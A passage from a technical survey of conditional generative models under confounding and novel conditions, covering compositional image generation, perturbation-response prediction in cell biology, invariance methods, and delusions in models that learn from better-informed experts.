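A network with such a score can handle a seventh object because it treats each area as it did in training, whatever the other areas contain. This structure also makes CoInD's penalty zero at every noise level, since each condition changes the score only in its own area. Requiring this structure is stricter than CoInD's requirement, and coloured digits do not have it because digit and colour affect the same pixels.

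The areas of a real scene are only roughly independent, since objects cast shadows and hide one another. Bradley shows that the dependence between areas limits the error from treating them as independent, and that noise reduces this dependence. A model could therefore determine the layout early in sampling, when local scores are most accurate, and resolve shadows and overlaps later.

Measurements of the three models fit this account. At high noise, the full-grid model's score near a location responded mainly to the mark at that location. The other two models either ignored the marks or responded to distant ones. Across several models and stages of training, those that responded more locally to the condition could also place more extra objects.

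To test whether locality was the cause, Bradley rebuilt the single-mark model to process each small patch of the image using only the marks inside it. With the same images and labels, its limit rose from two objects to nine. When Bradley enlarged the patches to cover the whole image, the model failed again, so the improvement did not come merely from training on patches. The local list model also drew more objects, but often put them in the wrong places, even with only three.

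This is strong evidence that locality can produce new combinations in simple scenes. It is weaker evidence about confounding, because the only link between locations in the training data was the limit on the number of objects.

The evidence from large image generators is weaker. Bradley asked Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) for a photograph of three different animals in specified positions, and it rarely placed all three correctly. Each word had almost the same influence at different places in the image. Concepts might still be separate in the network's internal features. If so, the changes caused by two unrelated concepts should have a cosine similarity of zero. For concepts from different categories, such as animals and art styles, the similarity was 0.27–0.33, compared with 0.41–0.47 within a category. The concepts are partly separate, but much less so than the theory requires. Bradley presents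 these results as only suggestive.

### Building the parts separately

Engineers can also design a generator so that its parts are separate from the start. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, used one network for an object's shape, one for its texture and one for the background. A fixed formula joins their outputs:

x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b

Here m is a mask that is close to 1 inside the object and 0 outside, f is the texture, b is the background, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. During training, all three networks receive the same label. Afterwards, a user can give each one a different label to request, for example, a mushroom with the texture of a barrel in front of a grey whale.

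Such a model can produce combinations that never occurred in training. Sauer and Geiger note that a standard model for separating attributes cannot generate a green zero if every zero in its training data is red. The new model can because its design adds information that the data lacks. For handwritten digits, the texture network shuffles patches of its output so that it cannot draw a shape. For photographs, the method also depends on networks that others had already trained.

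Sauer and Geiger used the recombined images to train classifiers. In the original training data, colour or texture predicted the digit at least 90% of the time, while in the test data only the shape did:

| Classifier trained on | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original and ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
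| Original and recombined images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. Ordinary generated images hardly helped, so the improvement came from breaking the correlations rather than from more data. On ImageNet, the extra constraints made the images less realistic. Their Inception score, a measure of image quality where higher is better, was 130.2, compared with 202.9 for the generator Sauer and Geiger built their model on.

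Dividing an image into shape, texture and background suits a picture of one object, but not a crowded scene or most medical images. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more flexible method that learns to change one labelled attribute of an existing image at a time. The paper states that the method works even with about 95% confounding.

Recombining images does not always separate the attributes. In their later paper, Reddy and colleagues give the example of CutMix, which joins patches from different images. If every 1 in the training data is white on green, each patch showing part of a 1 is still white on green.

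### Checking samples of a missing combination

When a combination has never occurred, there are no real images with which to compare the samples. Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift*, prove that the missing distribution is not identifiable without assumptions that relate it to the observed ones. No score based only on the observed data can therefore certify that samples follow it. They propose a more limited "trust score" for individual samples, where lower is better:

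T = R + F

An existing image network converts each image into a list of features. R measures how far a sample's features are from the average of the real training images, allowing for their normal variation. F is calculated from a difference for each requested attribute. For "smiling", this is the sample's distance to the average smiling face minus its distance to the average unsmiling one. F is the mean of these differences over all the attributes, after rescaling each by its typical values in real images.

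This requires data that show what each attribute does. If every training image had either all of four yes-or-no attributes or none of them, nobody could tell which attribute caused any difference between the two groups. Demirel and colleagues show that five of the 16 combinations are enough if one serves as a reference and each of the other four changes a different attribute. With fewer combinations, comparing every attribute would require further assumptions.

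However, the score can be confounded. To use more data, Demirel and colleagues compute the average smiling face from all smiling people, rather than only those who match the reference in other respects. If most smiling people in the data are women, this average also looks more female. The method therefore assumes that the other attributes contribute equally to both averages. On real images, the simplified comparison agreed with the stricter one at least 99% of the time for four attributes in CelebA. For gene-silencing treatments in microscope images of cells, where the differences are subtle, it agreed only 80% of the time.

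The researchers tested the score by discarding samples that scored worse than 95% of real images. For CelebA, they trained generators on the five combinations described above and requested samples of all 16. The filter kept 55–59% of the samples and reduced their excess distance from real images by 39–44%, compared with random selections of the same size. For unseen pairs of cell type and treatment, the reduction was 39–42%, but the filter kept only 4–6% of the samples.

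The main distance uses features from the same image network as some of the trust scores, which could make the improvement look larger than it is. Measurements of cell shape and texture from separate software provide a more independent check. With these measurements, filtering reduced the excess distance for unseen pairs by 18–29%.

The score can also save computation. In one CelebA experiment, a small additional network estimated the score after 83 of 250 sampling steps. Filtering at that point improved the results by 33%, and the sampler could skip the remaining two thirds of the steps for rejected images.

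Like any check of individual samples, the trust score cannot detect the wrong proportions of attributes across samples. If 90% of the faces generated for "smiling" are women, it can still accept them all, because it checks only the attributes the user requested.

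## Condition values never seen in training

Some requests contain a value that no training example had, such as an untested drug, a dose above the highest one tried, or a hospital that supplied no records. The generator then has to relate the new value to values in its training data. Some of the largest tests of this ability come from cell biology, because laboratories have measured the effects of thousands of genetic changes and can leave some of them out of training.

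### Untested genes and drugs

In a typical experiment, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene, then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. The intervention, which biologists call a perturbation, is the condition c, and the list of gene activities is x. Measuring a cell destroys it, so a model has to learn from separate groups of perturbed and unperturbed cells.

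If the network receives each gene as an arbitrary code, the code for a new gene carries no information about its effect. Models therefore use embeddings meant to place related perturbations close together. GEARS, a model from 2023, relies on a database of gene functions, while scGPT learns its embeddings from the gene activity of millions of cells. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* uses one network to encode drugs and another to encode altered proteins.

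Researchers test such models by withholding from training every cell that received certain perturbations. GEARS did well in its original test, reported in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, but the simple baselines in that test either predicted no change or used a linear calculation to estimate how effects spread through a gene network.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, chose baselines that were just as simple but harder to beat. For genes never perturbed in training, one baseline predicted the average response to all training perturbations, whatever the gene. The other was a linear model:

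Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Each column of Y is the average response to one perturbation, and b is the overall average. Each row of G describes one measured gene with ten numbers, and each row of P does the same for one perturbation. W is fitted to the training data. On three datasets, no deep learning model consistently beat either baseline.

The deep models' embeddings still had some value. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues put the embeddings from GEARS and scGPT into the linear model, it predicted as well as or better than the original networks. The best predictions came from a linear model with perturbation embeddings derived from experiments on a different cell line.

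They also tested pairs of genes, using a baseline that added the two separate effects, y_A + y_B − y_control. All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than this formula, even though they had trained on 62 pairs and the formula used none. Only about 4% of the measurements (5,035 of 124,000) differed detectably from the sum, so the formula was usually close. No model predicted these differences better than a baseline that assumed no change from unperturbed cells.

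*Diversity by Design* (2025) replies that common metrics reward models for predicting the average, and proposes measures that focus on the genes that respond. Other researchers looked for better embeddings. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 600 models and, on one dataset from the earlier benchmark, also found no clear advantage over simple baselines. But on a larger collection, with four cell lines and about 2,000 perturbations in each, embeddings based on known interactions between genes and proteins did much better. In one cell line, the best embedding closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average and the estimated limit set by experimental error.

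The method that achieved this simply averaged the responses to the training perturbations with the most similar embeddings. Cole and colleagues also gave the same embeddings to basic versions of a diffusion model and a flow-matching model, and neither beat the nearest-neighbour average. The comparison scored only average responses, so it did not measure how well the generators predicted how cells vary. For unseen drugs, no embedding clearly helped predict the size of the changes, although some helped predict which genes would change.

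Newer results are similar. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a trivial linear baseline beat every deep model tested on a large gene-silencing dataset. A nearest-neighbour method's predictions had a correlation of 0.21 with the true changes, compared with 0.59 if the method could have chosen neighbours by their true similarity. *VCBench* (2026) also found that simple reference models remained competitive on unseen perturbations. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as open, because foundation models do better on particular metrics in some recent benchmarks. So far, the choice of embedding seems to matter more than the choice of generator.

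### Shared effects, confounders and missing data

Predicting the average works well partly because many perturbations change cells in similar ways. Suppose each response is the sum of a shared part and an uncorrelated specific part, and the shared part has four times the variance across genes. A model that predicts only the shared part then has a correlation of 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 with every response, even though it makes the same prediction for every perturbation.

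*Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) calls consistent differences between perturbed and control cells "systematic variation". Across ten datasets, the amount of this variation correlated with the scores of both scGPT (0.91) and GEARS (0.95). *Systema* then measures changes from the average perturbed cell instead of the average control cell, which removes most of the shared difference. With this change, all scores for unseen single genes fell to low levels, though scGPT scored slightly higher than the others.

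scGPT had learned something beyond the average, however. It could partly predict which unseen perturbations would make chromosomes unstable, with a score of 0.73 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Viñas Torné and colleagues include confounders among the sources of systematic variation, but the sources need different treatment:

- **Batch.** If a laboratory perturbs different genes on different days, the day can influence both c and x. It is then a confounder. *TxPert* deals with batches by matching perturbed cells with appropriate controls.
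- **Cell state.** The state of a cell before the experiment is a confounder if it affects which perturbation the cell receives. But a perturbation can also change the state. In one cell line, 46% of perturbed cells were in the first phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of control cells, probably because damaged chromosomes had stopped the cells from dividing. Adjusting for the phase would remove part of the real effect.
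- **Choice of genes.** Researchers often study genes with related functions, whose perturbations naturally have similar effects. This can make a test too easy without confounding anything.

Even without confounding, a model can fail because the new response is unlike any in its training data. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined part of a model called STATE in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*. They found that its accuracy fell as the true response became less similar to the nearest training response. Because the true response is unknown at prediction time, they used the predicted response to measure this distance. The resulting score had an average rank correlation with accuracy of 0.81 in absolute value, compared with 0.88 for the true distance. Users can use the score to detect poor coverage, but a confounded prediction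 could still closely resemble a training response.

### Choosing where the flow starts

SP-FM, a generator from Rubbi and colleagues, addresses missing coverage by changing where flow matching starts. Standard flow matching starts from the same Gaussian noise for every condition. SP-FM starts from a mixture of Gaussians, and small networks predict their positions and weights from the condition's embedding. If two drugs have similar embeddings, their samples start in similar places, and the flow only has to correct the remaining differences.

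Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a training condition and take a batch of its real examples.
2. Draw the same number of starting points from the mixture predicted for that condition.
3. Pair the starting points with the real examples so that the total squared distance is as small as possible.
4. Either train the flow to move each starting point to its partner, or adjust the mixture to bring the pairs closer together.

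Training first updates only the flow, then alternates between the flow and the mixture, and finally holds the mixture fixed while the flow finishes learning.

Rubbi and colleagues argue that a fixed start makes the model treat each condition as a separate problem. This seems too strong, because a standard model also uses one network for all conditions and can learn similar flows for similar embeddings. In their theoretical analysis, once the mixture is known, having more Gaussians leaves less freedom in the flow. But they assume that the networks predict the right mixture for a new condition, which is much of what they would have to prove to guarantee extrapolation.

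The experiments measured the energy distance between generated and real data for withheld conditions, where lower is better:

| Data | Standard flow matching | SP-FM |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia cells, genes switched on | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| Lung cancer cells, drugs | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Astrocytes, gene edits | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Jurkat cells, genes silenced | 28.0 | 27.3 |
| Cell images, drugs | 18.9 | 2.4 |
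| Cell images, genes silenced | 20.6 | 1.7 |

When 70% of the perturbations were withheld, the error on gene activity fell by only 2–6%. The paper calls this improvement substantial, but it compares SP-FM with standard flow matching and not with the average or the linear model. These results therefore don't show that SP-FM would beat those baselines, which have outperformed other deep models.

The improvement on images was far larger, but better extrapolation may not be the main reason. SP-FM generated 768 numbers that summarise each image, and in a separate test, the error of standard flow matching grew more than tenfold as the data went from 50 to 500 dimensions, while SP-FM's error stayed stable. A comparison on the training treatments would show how much of the gain came from handling many dimensions better. SP-FM also improved on standard flow matching for rotated letters, but every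 withheld angle lay between two training angles, so the model only had to interpolate.

SP-FM does not correct for confounding. It learns p(x|c), and starting closer to the recorded data means starting closer to the confounded distribution. Training SP-FM on the traffic archive would pull both the starting distribution for hot days and the finished samples towards 74% light traffic.

### Learning what stays the same across sites

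A treatment's results may differ in a new laboratory or hospital, even if the treatment itself appeared in the training data. *OCCAM* (2026) tested five deep models on cells that differed from the training data in both cell line and measurement technique. The models' average errors in predicted gene activity were 0.14–0.20, compared with 0.014 for a baseline that predicted the average control cell. Occam recovered the pattern of changes better than the other deep models, so some of what it learned carried over even though its predicted overall levels of gene activity were wrong.

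Several training methods are meant to find such knowledge by comparing data from different environments, for example different sites. Let R_e be the model's average loss in environment e. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the data. Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the largest R_e. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this method suits a deployment that resembles a mixture of the training environments. The expected loss on any such mixture cannot exceed the largest R_e.

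Minimizing the worst-group loss protects against a bad mixture of groups, but it does not necessarily remove confounding. Suppose a forecaster predicts the probability of light traffic on hot days, with holidays and workdays as the two groups and squared error as the loss. The probability is 0.8 on holidays and 0.2 on workdays, so the worst-group answer is the midpoint, 0.5. This equals p(x|do(c)) in the traffic example only because half of all days are holidays. If 30% were holidays, p(x|do(c)) would be 0.38, but the worst-group answer would still be 0.5.

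Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, instead looks for features Φ for which the same predictor w is best everywhere:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w minimises R_e(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

For squared error, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) states the goal as making the average outcome given Φ the same in every environment. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) gives an example in which the environments differ in how much noise they have. A regression that uses only the outcome's cause has the same coefficients in every environment. If the regression also used an effect of the outcome, its coefficients could change with the noise, and IRM would reject that feature.

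The exact problem is hard to solve because it contains a separate minimisation for every environment. The practical version described in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) fixes w at 1 and penalises the squared gradient of each R_e with respect to w. If this gradient is zero, a small change to w would not reduce the loss in that environment. A related method, risk extrapolation, penalises the variance of R_e across environments.

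IRM's test can reject a real cause if a hidden confounder is present. In the example where a coin toss made half of the hospitals raise every dose by one unit, patients on a given dose are less ill, on average, in the hospitals that raised doses. If dose c and fatigue are measured from their overall averages, the average fatigue at dose c is 2c − 0.5 in those hospitals and 2c + 0.5 in the others. The prediction of fatigue from dose therefore differs between the two groups, although an extra unit of the drug has the same effect in both.

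Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, allows for hidden confounding in linear models. It uses a recorded outside variable, the anchor, to split the prediction error into two parts and minimises

E[(part not explained by the anchor)²] + γ E[(part explained by the anchor)²]

With γ = 1, the method is ordinary regression. If the coin toss is the anchor, the fitted slope is 1 + 2/(2 + γ/4), which falls from 1.89 at γ = 1 to 1.5 at γ = 8 and approaches the causal slope of 1 as γ grows. The method guarantees the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to √γ times as large as those the anchor caused in training. With γ = 8, the guarantee covers dose shifts of up to about 1.4 units from the average, compared with 0.5 in the records. It holds only if future shifts act in the same directions as the anchor did and everything else stays the same.

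Methods of this kind often failed to beat ordinary training in practice. On DomainBed, a 2020 benchmark for classifying images from new sources, carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well on average as the specialised methods. There are several plausible reasons:

- **Too few environments.** Some combination of many spurious features may look equally reliable in all of them. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which IRM's success depends on the number of environments and the dimension of the spurious features.
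- **Networks that fit everything.** A large classifier can bring its training loss close to zero in every environment. The largest loss, the variance of the losses and IRM's gradient penalty are then all close to zero too, whichever features the network uses.
- **Mild changes.** A spurious feature remains useful if the new site resembles the old ones, as the confounded slope does for doses that doctors choose in the usual way. A method that found the causal slope would lose on such a test set.

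A diffusion model's loss never reaches zero, so the model cannot avoid these penalties this way. But its minimum loss also depends on how much the data vary. Worst-group training might therefore concentrate on the site with the most varied images, even if the model already fits that site as well as possible.

*Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) uses invariance differently. It trains an autoencoder with one set of hidden variables for content that is stable across environments and another for features of the environment. The paper questions whether a purely invariant sample makes sense, asking what a "brightness-invariant X-ray" would look like. Its model instead keeps the content and replaces the environmental features with those of a site in the training data. This could make scans from a new hospital look like familiar ones, but it would not generate the new hospital's own images.

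*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) combines a diffusion model with a penalty on the variance of prediction errors across constructed environments. The penalty encourages the encoder to extract stable patterns, but it applies to a prediction task, so it does not make the diffusion model sample from p(x|do(c)).

### When unseen perturbations are predictable

Extrapolation becomes possible if perturbations have simple effects in some hidden space, even if their effects on the measurements are complicated. von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, assume that

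z = z₀ + Wc, x = f(z)

Here z₀ is the hidden state of an unperturbed cell, c is a list of how much of each perturbation the cell received, and W gives the shift due to each. The unknown function f turns hidden states into measurements. Their theorem requires that

- f is smooth and invertible,
- z₀ is Gaussian, with the same distribution in every experiment,
- the shifts in the training data, relative to a reference condition, cover every direction of the hidden space.

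The training data then determine the hidden space and the observed shifts, up to a rotation or reflection. They also determine the whole distribution of x for any new perturbation whose difference from the reference is a weighted sum of the differences seen in training.

We can see why by comparing densities in hidden coordinates where reference cells have a standard Gaussian distribution and perturbation e shifts its mean to m_e. The log-ratio of the perturbed density to the reference density at z is m_e·z − ‖m_e‖²/2. The function f rescales both densities by the same factor, so their ratio is the same in the measurements. Each perturbation therefore reveals one linear combination of the hidden coordinates, and enough different perturbations reveal them all.

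A higher dose of a tested drug satisfies the condition on new perturbations, provided its hidden effect is proportional to the dose. A completely new gene does not satisfy it if each gene has its own entry in c, but embeddings can solve this problem. In one of the paper's examples, the embedding of a third gene equals the first gene's embedding plus 0.2 times the second's. If hidden shifts are linear in the embeddings, the third gene's shift must equal the first gene's shift plus 0.2 times the second's. The prediction now depends on the assumption about embeddings, so a database that places unrelated genes close together would give a wrong prediction.

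To apply the theory, von Kügelgen and colleagues train an autoencoder called PDAE. It encodes cells from one experiment, shifts their hidden states by W times the difference between the perturbations in that experiment and a second one, and decodes the result. They train it by comparing the generated distribution with real cells from the second experiment, for all pairs of experiments.

In simulations that met its assumptions, PDAE predicted unseen distributions almost perfectly if their hidden states resembled those in training. When a perturbation moved cells into an unfamiliar part of the hidden space, the model still found the correct hidden distribution, but the decoder had little training data there and distorted the output. On real data with unseen pairs of genes, PDAE beat earlier deep models but only matched a linear regression on average gene activity. High measurement noise may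 explain why the more flexible model had no advantage over the regression.

The theorem addresses gaps in the conditions covered by training and doesn't account for confounding. If batches with different unperturbed cells received different perturbations, z₀ would no longer have the same distribution in every experiment, and the perturbation effects the model learns could include differences between batches.

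### Extrapolating with a hidden confounder

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, allow a hidden confounder at a later point in the process. In the notation used here, an action c changes a hidden state z, which affects both some recorded features s and an outcome x:

z = Mc + v, s = g(z), x = ℓ(z) + e

A confounder u may influence both v and e, so the relation between z and x can be misleading. But c must be independent of u, as when an experimenter chooses it at random. The average outcome after setting c to a tested value therefore equals the average recorded at that value. Predicting the average outside the tested range is harder, because many curves fit all the recorded averages but differ there.

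The solution uses the variation in v. Even if c covers a narrow range, z can take any value if v can, so the data contain information about ℓ far beyond the tested actions. The method has four steps:

1. Train an encoder that computes hidden states from s. A decoder must be able to reconstruct s from them, and their average must be a linear function of c.
2. Regress the encoded states on c. The residuals estimate v.
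3. Fit x as the sum of a function of the encoded state and a function of the residual. The second function absorbs the confounding.
4. Move c to the new value, add the recorded residuals to the predicted state, and average the first function, correcting its constant so that it matches the average outcome in the records.

For example, let z be the level of a drug in the body, measured from its average, with z = c + v, where c is the dose and v is standard normal. Suppose fatigue is z² + 2v plus noise, and researchers tested only doses from −1 to 1. At the untested dose c = 3, average fatigue is the average of (3 + v)², which is 10. The term 2v averages zero because setting the dose does not change v. In a regression of fatigue on z alone, this term would look like an effect of the drug.

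Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the encoder recovers z up to a linear transformation and a constant, which is enough for the prediction. The main assumptions are that c affects z linearly, that v is independent of c and can take every value, and that different hidden states produce different features. The actions must also cover a continuous region, and the functions and distributions must be smooth enough. The theorem covers the average outcome, not its whole distribution.

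The evidence comes from simulations. In one set, the researchers trained models on actions between −1 and 1 in each dimension and tested them on actions between −3 and −1, with 2, 4 or 10 dimensions. Their method had a much lower error than a neural network that predicted x directly from c, and did about as well as a version that received the true z. In a one-dimensional test, the method extrapolated almost perfectly when the training range was −1.2 to 1.2, but less well when the range was narrower.

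Doses chosen by doctors cannot serve as the action, because they depend on the severity of the illness. A random increase in the dose could serve as the action, with the final dose as z. Tossing a coin to choose between no increase and an increase of one unit would not be enough to determine a general curve for the drug's effect, because a pattern in fatigue that repeated with every unit of dose could come from either the drug or the severity. If hospitals instead drew each increase at random from the range 0 to 1, the records would be enough to determine average fatigue after an increase of 3 units, even if the drug's effect followed a curve.

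## When the condition is an action

The doctors in the dose example knew how ill their patients were, but the records did not include this. A similar gap arises whenever a model learns from people or agents who knew more than the recordings contain. What they knew, u, influenced their action c and also affects the outcome x. If the model then chooses actions itself, its earlier actions also become part of the condition for its next prediction, which adds a further difficulty.

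### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example involving two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a series from the earlier ones, is trained on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not on the prize's location, u. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half of the time and always finds the prize.

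When the model chooses a box itself, it picks one at random and then predicts a prize with probability 1, whichever box it picked. The correct probability is 1/2. The expert's choice of box 1 is evidence that the prize is there, but the model's choice is not, because the prize's location didn't influence that choice. Ortega and colleagues call this error a delusion.

Their correction is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. After an action c and an outcome x, there are two ways to update the probability of u:

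p(u|c,x) ∝ p(u) p(c|u) p(x|c,u)

p(u|do(c),x) ∝ p(u) p(x|c,u)

The factor p(c|u) is the probability that an expert who knew u would choose c. It belongs in the calculation only if the expert made the choice. Without it, opening a box leaves the probabilities for u at one half each until the contents are visible. (The expert never opens the wrong box, so the records violate positivity. Ortega and colleagues assume that the rules of the game are known.)

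In a second example, the model plays five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model plays a machine and wins nothing, the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any one of the others, should fall to a third of their previous value. But if the model treats its choice as the expert's, it also multiplies the odds by 6, so a loss doubles them. In one run of 20 rounds, a model that did this played the same bad machine 19 times and won five times. It settled on a bad machine in two of three sample runs. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it mostly played the best machine by the end of all three runs.

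### Teaching by an expert who sees more

A trained network has no separate factor p(c|u) for an engineer to delete. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a training procedure called counterfactual teaching:

1. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next actions and draws one.
2. An expert who knows u reveals what they would have done at this point.
3. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's action.
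4. The model's own action goes into the history, and the environment responds to it.

The model also learns to predict the environment's responses in the usual way. It draws its actions without access to u, so they add no information about u to the history, just as random assignment in an experiment carries no information about hidden causes. The model therefore learns to draw conclusions about u only from the consequences of its actions.

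The procedure resembles DAgger, an algorithm in which an expert labels the situations that a learner reaches. DAgger is meant to reduce errors in unfamiliar situations. Its advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but the bias from hidden knowledge remains even if those predictions are perfect.

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who is available during training. With recordings alone, it fails as soon as the model's action differs from the recorded one, because the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that starts with the model's action may have a different u. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem that more recordings would not solve.

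### Later tests on language models

A language model's own words are also actions, and it predicts each new word from text that includes them. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and base later text on it.

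Douglas and colleagues argue that retraining a model on its own actions and their real results removes the delusion without an expert. They tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches, ten with the same correct setting in every game and five with a random one. The experts in the training games knew all 15 settings, so a small transformer trained on those games learned to predict that the lock would open once it had set the switches. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, including those in which the lock stayed shut. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between its predictions and the true chance of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it could not know the five random settings. The expert games still helped, since a model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

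Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models for future work, but a recent training method, on-policy self-distillation, provides related evidence. A student model writes a solution to a problem. The teacher, a copy of the model that has also seen the answer, assigns probabilities to each next word, and the student learns to match them. This is close to counterfactual teaching because the text so far is the student's own and the better-informed teacher shows how it would continue.

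*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how much the teacher's extra information matters. Starting from failed partial solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. The student cannot see the answer, so it can at best match the teacher's predictions averaged over everything the teacher might have seen.

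This average can be useless. In an example from *PAST* (2026), a student must write a string of T digits, each 0 or 1, and succeeds only if all the digits are the same. It starts by choosing each digit at random. Its teacher is given the last digit of the student's finished attempt and recommends that digit at every position, so the teacher on its own would always succeed. But the student has not yet written the last digit, so given what it has written so far, the recommendation is as likely to be 0 as 1. Training therefore leaves the student choosing at random, and with ten digits it succeeds about 0.2% of the time.

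Ordinary imitation of the teacher's own strings would work perfectly here, because the student would learn to repeat its own first digit. Treating one's own action as evidence is harmless when success depends only on being consistent, but not when the hidden variable is a fact about the world, as with the prize.

The teacher's knowledge can also affect how the student reasons. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) remarks that a teacher stops hesitating when it knows the answer, and *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites research in which learning from such a teacher suppressed checking and self-correction. The student probably stops checking because it imitates an average over teachers that never check their work. These studies concern information the student lacks and do not measure how often a language model is misled by its own words.

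A model also has to recognise its own words before it can treat them as interventions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when someone inserts an out-of-place word into one of Claude's replies, Claude typically says the word was unintentional. Models can sometimes tell their own words from inserted ones, but this does not show that they discount their own guesses as evidence.

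### World models trained on careful experts

A world model takes a scene and an action and generates what happens next, often as a video. Engineers use world models to choose actions or to test driving software and robots without risking real accidents.

A hedge at a junction might hide the traffic from a car's camera but not from its driver. Another car is coming half of the time. Drivers pull out 90% of the time if the road is clear and 2% of the time if a car is coming, and pulling out in front of a car causes a collision half of the time. In a thousand such situations, drivers pull out 460 times and have 5 collisions, so 1.1% of their attempts end in a collision. If software that saw only the camera image pulled out every time, it would have 250 collisions, or 25% of its attempts. A world model that perfectly fitted recordings of these drivers would generate a collision in only 1.1% of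 its videos of the car pulling out.

World models can also make unsafe actions look safe when there is no hidden common cause. If everyone in the recordings steers along the road, a network can fit the recordings while ignoring the steering input. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) proves that when each situation appears with only one action, a predictor that ignores the action can fit the data as well as any other. For a scene s, such a predictor gives the distribution of outcomes x averaged over the actions c that experts take there, Σ_c p(x|s,c) p(c|s). If the steering input would take the car off the road, the predictor still shows the car staying on it.

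Better coverage of actions can fix this second failure but not the error at the junction. Research on world models mostly deals with coverage. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), for example, explicitly assumes that the model's conditional prediction equals the interventional one.

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) changed the action while keeping the scene fixed to test whether models ignore actions. The models' predictions changed less in situations where the training goal had tightly constrained the behaviour of the experts who were recorded for training. In one task, the experts pushed a block to a target, so whenever they were far from the block, they moved towards it. A model trained on these recordings did poorly when the new goal was to avoid the block. Some models received the exact positions of all relevant objects, so missing visual information could not explain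 their errors. On new tasks that involved contact with objects, their prediction errors still often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a robot world model that was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations but still generated realistic failures, such as stopping short of the target. The model may have learned about such failures from the data it was trained on before fine-tuning.

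### Adding mistakes to the training data

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving model on about 4 million clips of web video, 85,000 clips of real driving with recorded actions, and 88,000 clips from the driving simulator CARLA. An expert program drove the car in some of the simulated clips, and the steering and speed were random in others. The researchers then measured how far the motion in the generated videos departed from the requested path, using real scenes from a separate dataset. The error was 1.18 when the model was trained without the simulated clips and 0.86 when it was trained with them, compared with 0.58 for real videos of the same scenes.

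That test used only expert actions. For unsafe actions, the evidence is that people who compared videos preferred ReSim's for realism and for following the requested path. Another test used ReSim's videos to choose between two driving programs in 300 scenes where one failed and the other succeeded. Each program alone scored about 47 out of 100. Choosing by the videos scored 69.7 when ReSim was trained without the simulated clips and 74.1 when it was trained with them, while a perfect choice would have scored 94.2. The simulated clips included expert actions as well as random ones, so neither comparison isolates the effect of random actions.

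Xu and colleagues created mistakes more systematically for robot arms. Their method, CureWM, changes the actions in a successful demonstration from some point on, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early. A robot or simulator then carries out the new sequence to check whether it fails, since some altered sequences still succeed. The model trains on both successes and failures.

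The researchers evaluated a model that predicts how well a sequence of actions will turn out, on a scale where a value above 0.5 counted as predicting success. They used 484 failed sequences that were not in training:

| Training data | Failures predicted to succeed | Average value for successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 79.5% | 0.003 |
| With CureWM, main run | 30.2% | 0.282 |

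Three further CureWM runs gave 37.6–43.0% in the first column. A related test on a real robot arm compared generated videos with recordings of success and failure. The number of failures that looked more like successes fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

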